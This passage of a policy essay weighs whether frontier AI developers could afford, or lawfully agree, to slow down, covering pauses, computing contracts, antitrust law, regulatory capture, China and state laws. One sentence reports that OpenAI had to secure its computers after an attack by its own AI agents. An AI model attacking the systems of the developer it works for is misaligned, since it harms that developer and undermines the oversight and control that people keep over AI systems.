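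Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not stop, and said in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

OpenAI came through the pauses well. On 17 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The pauses might have contributed to the lack of growth, but so might competition or prices.

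Nolan reports that the US government also imposed a pause that summer, using export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half in the following quarter.

A frontier developer can therefore stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain near the top. That is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and a company that stopped for six months could fare very differently. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause, since it needed to secure its computers after an attack by its own agents. But its experience weakens the claim that even a short delay would make a company fall behind. The second reason for not slowing down alone looks stronger, since OpenAI's pauses did not persuade Anthropic to stop.

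### How spending commitments raise the cost of delay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, and has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for it. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

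Such commitments make waiting more expensive. In the earlier example, a company with $60 billion in turnover expected a new model to bring in $500 million a month, or $300 million after computing costs. If it rents computers only when it needs them, a month's delay costs it $300 million in profit. If it has already signed a contract for the computers, it still has to pay the $200 million in computing costs, so the delay costs it the full $500 million.

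A fixed computing contract also makes fines a weaker deterrent. To deter that company from releasing the model a month early, the probability of the maximum fine under the AI Act has to exceed 28% with a fixed contract, compared with about 17% if the company can avoid the computing costs.

Short-term computing contracts would make a pause cheaper, but companies pay more for that flexibility. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts. A company would also lose less money during a delay if it used some of the computers for other work, such as testing the new model or serving customers of the old one.

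An agreement with competitors would solve only part of this problem. If every developer waited for two months, none would lose customers to the others, but each would still have to pay for its computers. The delay would also affect investors, many of whom are ordinary savers. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. If a government ordered a long slowdown, pension funds would probably object as well as AI companies.

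### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

American antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree not to compete. For example, if the only two bakeries in a town agreed to bake 20% less bread, they could raise the price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under the "rule of reason". But they treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

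A joint pause could look very similar. AI companies would agree not to develop or sell better models for a while, and a subscriber might pay the same $20 a month for an older one. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a safety test, every developer of similar models pauses.

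| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits what the others can sell |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court could condemn it without considering safety |

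The versions of a joint slowdown most likely to work are therefore the riskiest in court. A company that wants to be sure its rivals have stopped needs written commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. If a court found that a two-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers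 $10 each, the companies would owe $300 million.

Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Plaintiffs usually need more than similar public statements, because competitors can reach the same opinion separately. Evidence that the companies had privately agreed on release dates would make the case much stronger.

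Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". A waiver could hide ordinary collusion, because executives who meet to discuss a dangerous model could easily go on to discuss its price.

Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, but he would welcome guidance from regulators on what the companies may agree to. A proposal in Lawfare, for example, would have the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such an announcement would reassure companies that want to share information about a new way to steal models. It would help less with a joint pause, because state attorneys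 general and private customers could still sue.

A statute would be safer than a private agreement. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered every developer to stop when its model failed a certain test, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. This is one advantage of Amodei's November proposals, though Congress would have to pass them.

### Whether the proposals would protect the companies

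David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He objects that leading companies want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell cheap copies of their medicines. Critics of the European standards committees have a different concern, that companies will weaken their own rules.

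Safety rules can favor large companies over small ones. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about three hours' revenue, while a start-up might have to close. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei replied to a similar attack in August by saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones. An exemption for small companies would address much of the problem. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

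Competition among the largest companies is harder to protect. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and both had to wait 90 days, Anthropic would still be three months ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He thinks Amodei should have less power over the industry. But an equal wait would not stop the rival from building a better model. It would matter more if Anthropic's preferred tests were easier for its own models to pass, which is a good reason for the government to choose the tests.

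Richard Seymour is more suspicious. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), he argues that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's importance and attract investment. This is probably partly true, since a product that could threaten humanity must also be powerful. But it doesn't explain why a company would ask for evaluators in its offices or for a law that lets the government stop its training. Passing that law would be a good way to test whether the warnings are only advertising.

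Amodei argues that Anthropic has also improved the industry by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for talent could plausibly have this effect, but the evidence is his own account. This pressure would work best for practices that hurt a company less than losing good researchers would, which might not include a long delay.

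### Whether careful staff should stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged the staff who care most about safety to resign. Resignations can cost a company as much as it gains from an early release, as in the earlier example of 50 departing researchers. People who leave can also criticise the company more freely and help regulators, who struggle to hire experts.

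The case for staying is that somebody will do the work anyway. If the most cautious tenth of a company's researchers left, those deciding whether its next model was safe would be less cautious on average. The July letter might also have attracted less attention if only former employees had signed it.

An employee's choice between resigning and staying may depend on whether they can delay a release. A researcher whose warnings managers regularly ignore loses little influence by resigning, while one who can stop a dangerous training run may do more good by staying. This influence may not last, because the more research AI can do, the more easily companies can replace people who object. Axios reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

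### Developers in China

A rule for American companies would not directly slow Chinese ones. If American developers were eight months ahead and the new waits set them back four months each year, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would catch up in two years. They would have no American safeguards and, under Amodei's assumptions, would give an authoritarian government more power. He proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it. The two governments' talks in autumn 2026 produced no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

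The example may overstate the danger. Some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic wants the government to stop companies from doing this on an industrial scale, according to Willison. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Chinese leaders also have reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. But an American company cannot tell whether a Chinese rival has stopped, so a lasting agreement would need inspections that both governments trusted.

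### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Even a successful slowdown might do little for people harmed by existing AI products. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill that would allow the government to act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Critics objected that the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

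A threshold of this kind can exclude serious harms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, the death toll would exceed 50, but no single incident would meet the threshold. An algorithm that wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants could also fall outside the definition, because it would not kill anyone.

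Defenders of a narrow rule can reply that a law against one danger does not have to solve every problem, and that some of its measures would also help with other harms. For instance, an evaluator inside a company might notice that managers had ignored a warning about teenagers' safety. The narrow focus becomes a bigger problem if Congress uses a law on catastrophic risk to override state laws on other harms, such as California's rules for companion chatbots.

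Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI’s existential crisis* that the public, who fund and fuel AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Amodei's five November proposals mostly aim to prevent disasters, and a company could follow them all while its products made work worse or its profits went to very few people. Supporters of AI can answer that growth pays for hospitals and pensions, and that faster medical research would benefit nearly everyone. Those benefits depend on who can afford the results, and slower development would not change that.

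### The law by December 2026

Congress had passed none of Amodei's five proposals by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic, even though the heads of its main competitors had supported his call in September. Amodei said that a White House accord on AI had encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators. However, a company that refused would not be breaking a statute.

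American states had done more. California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance worldwide. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it sets no waiting period before they use or sell a new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what the new model in the earlier example would bring in every hour and a half.
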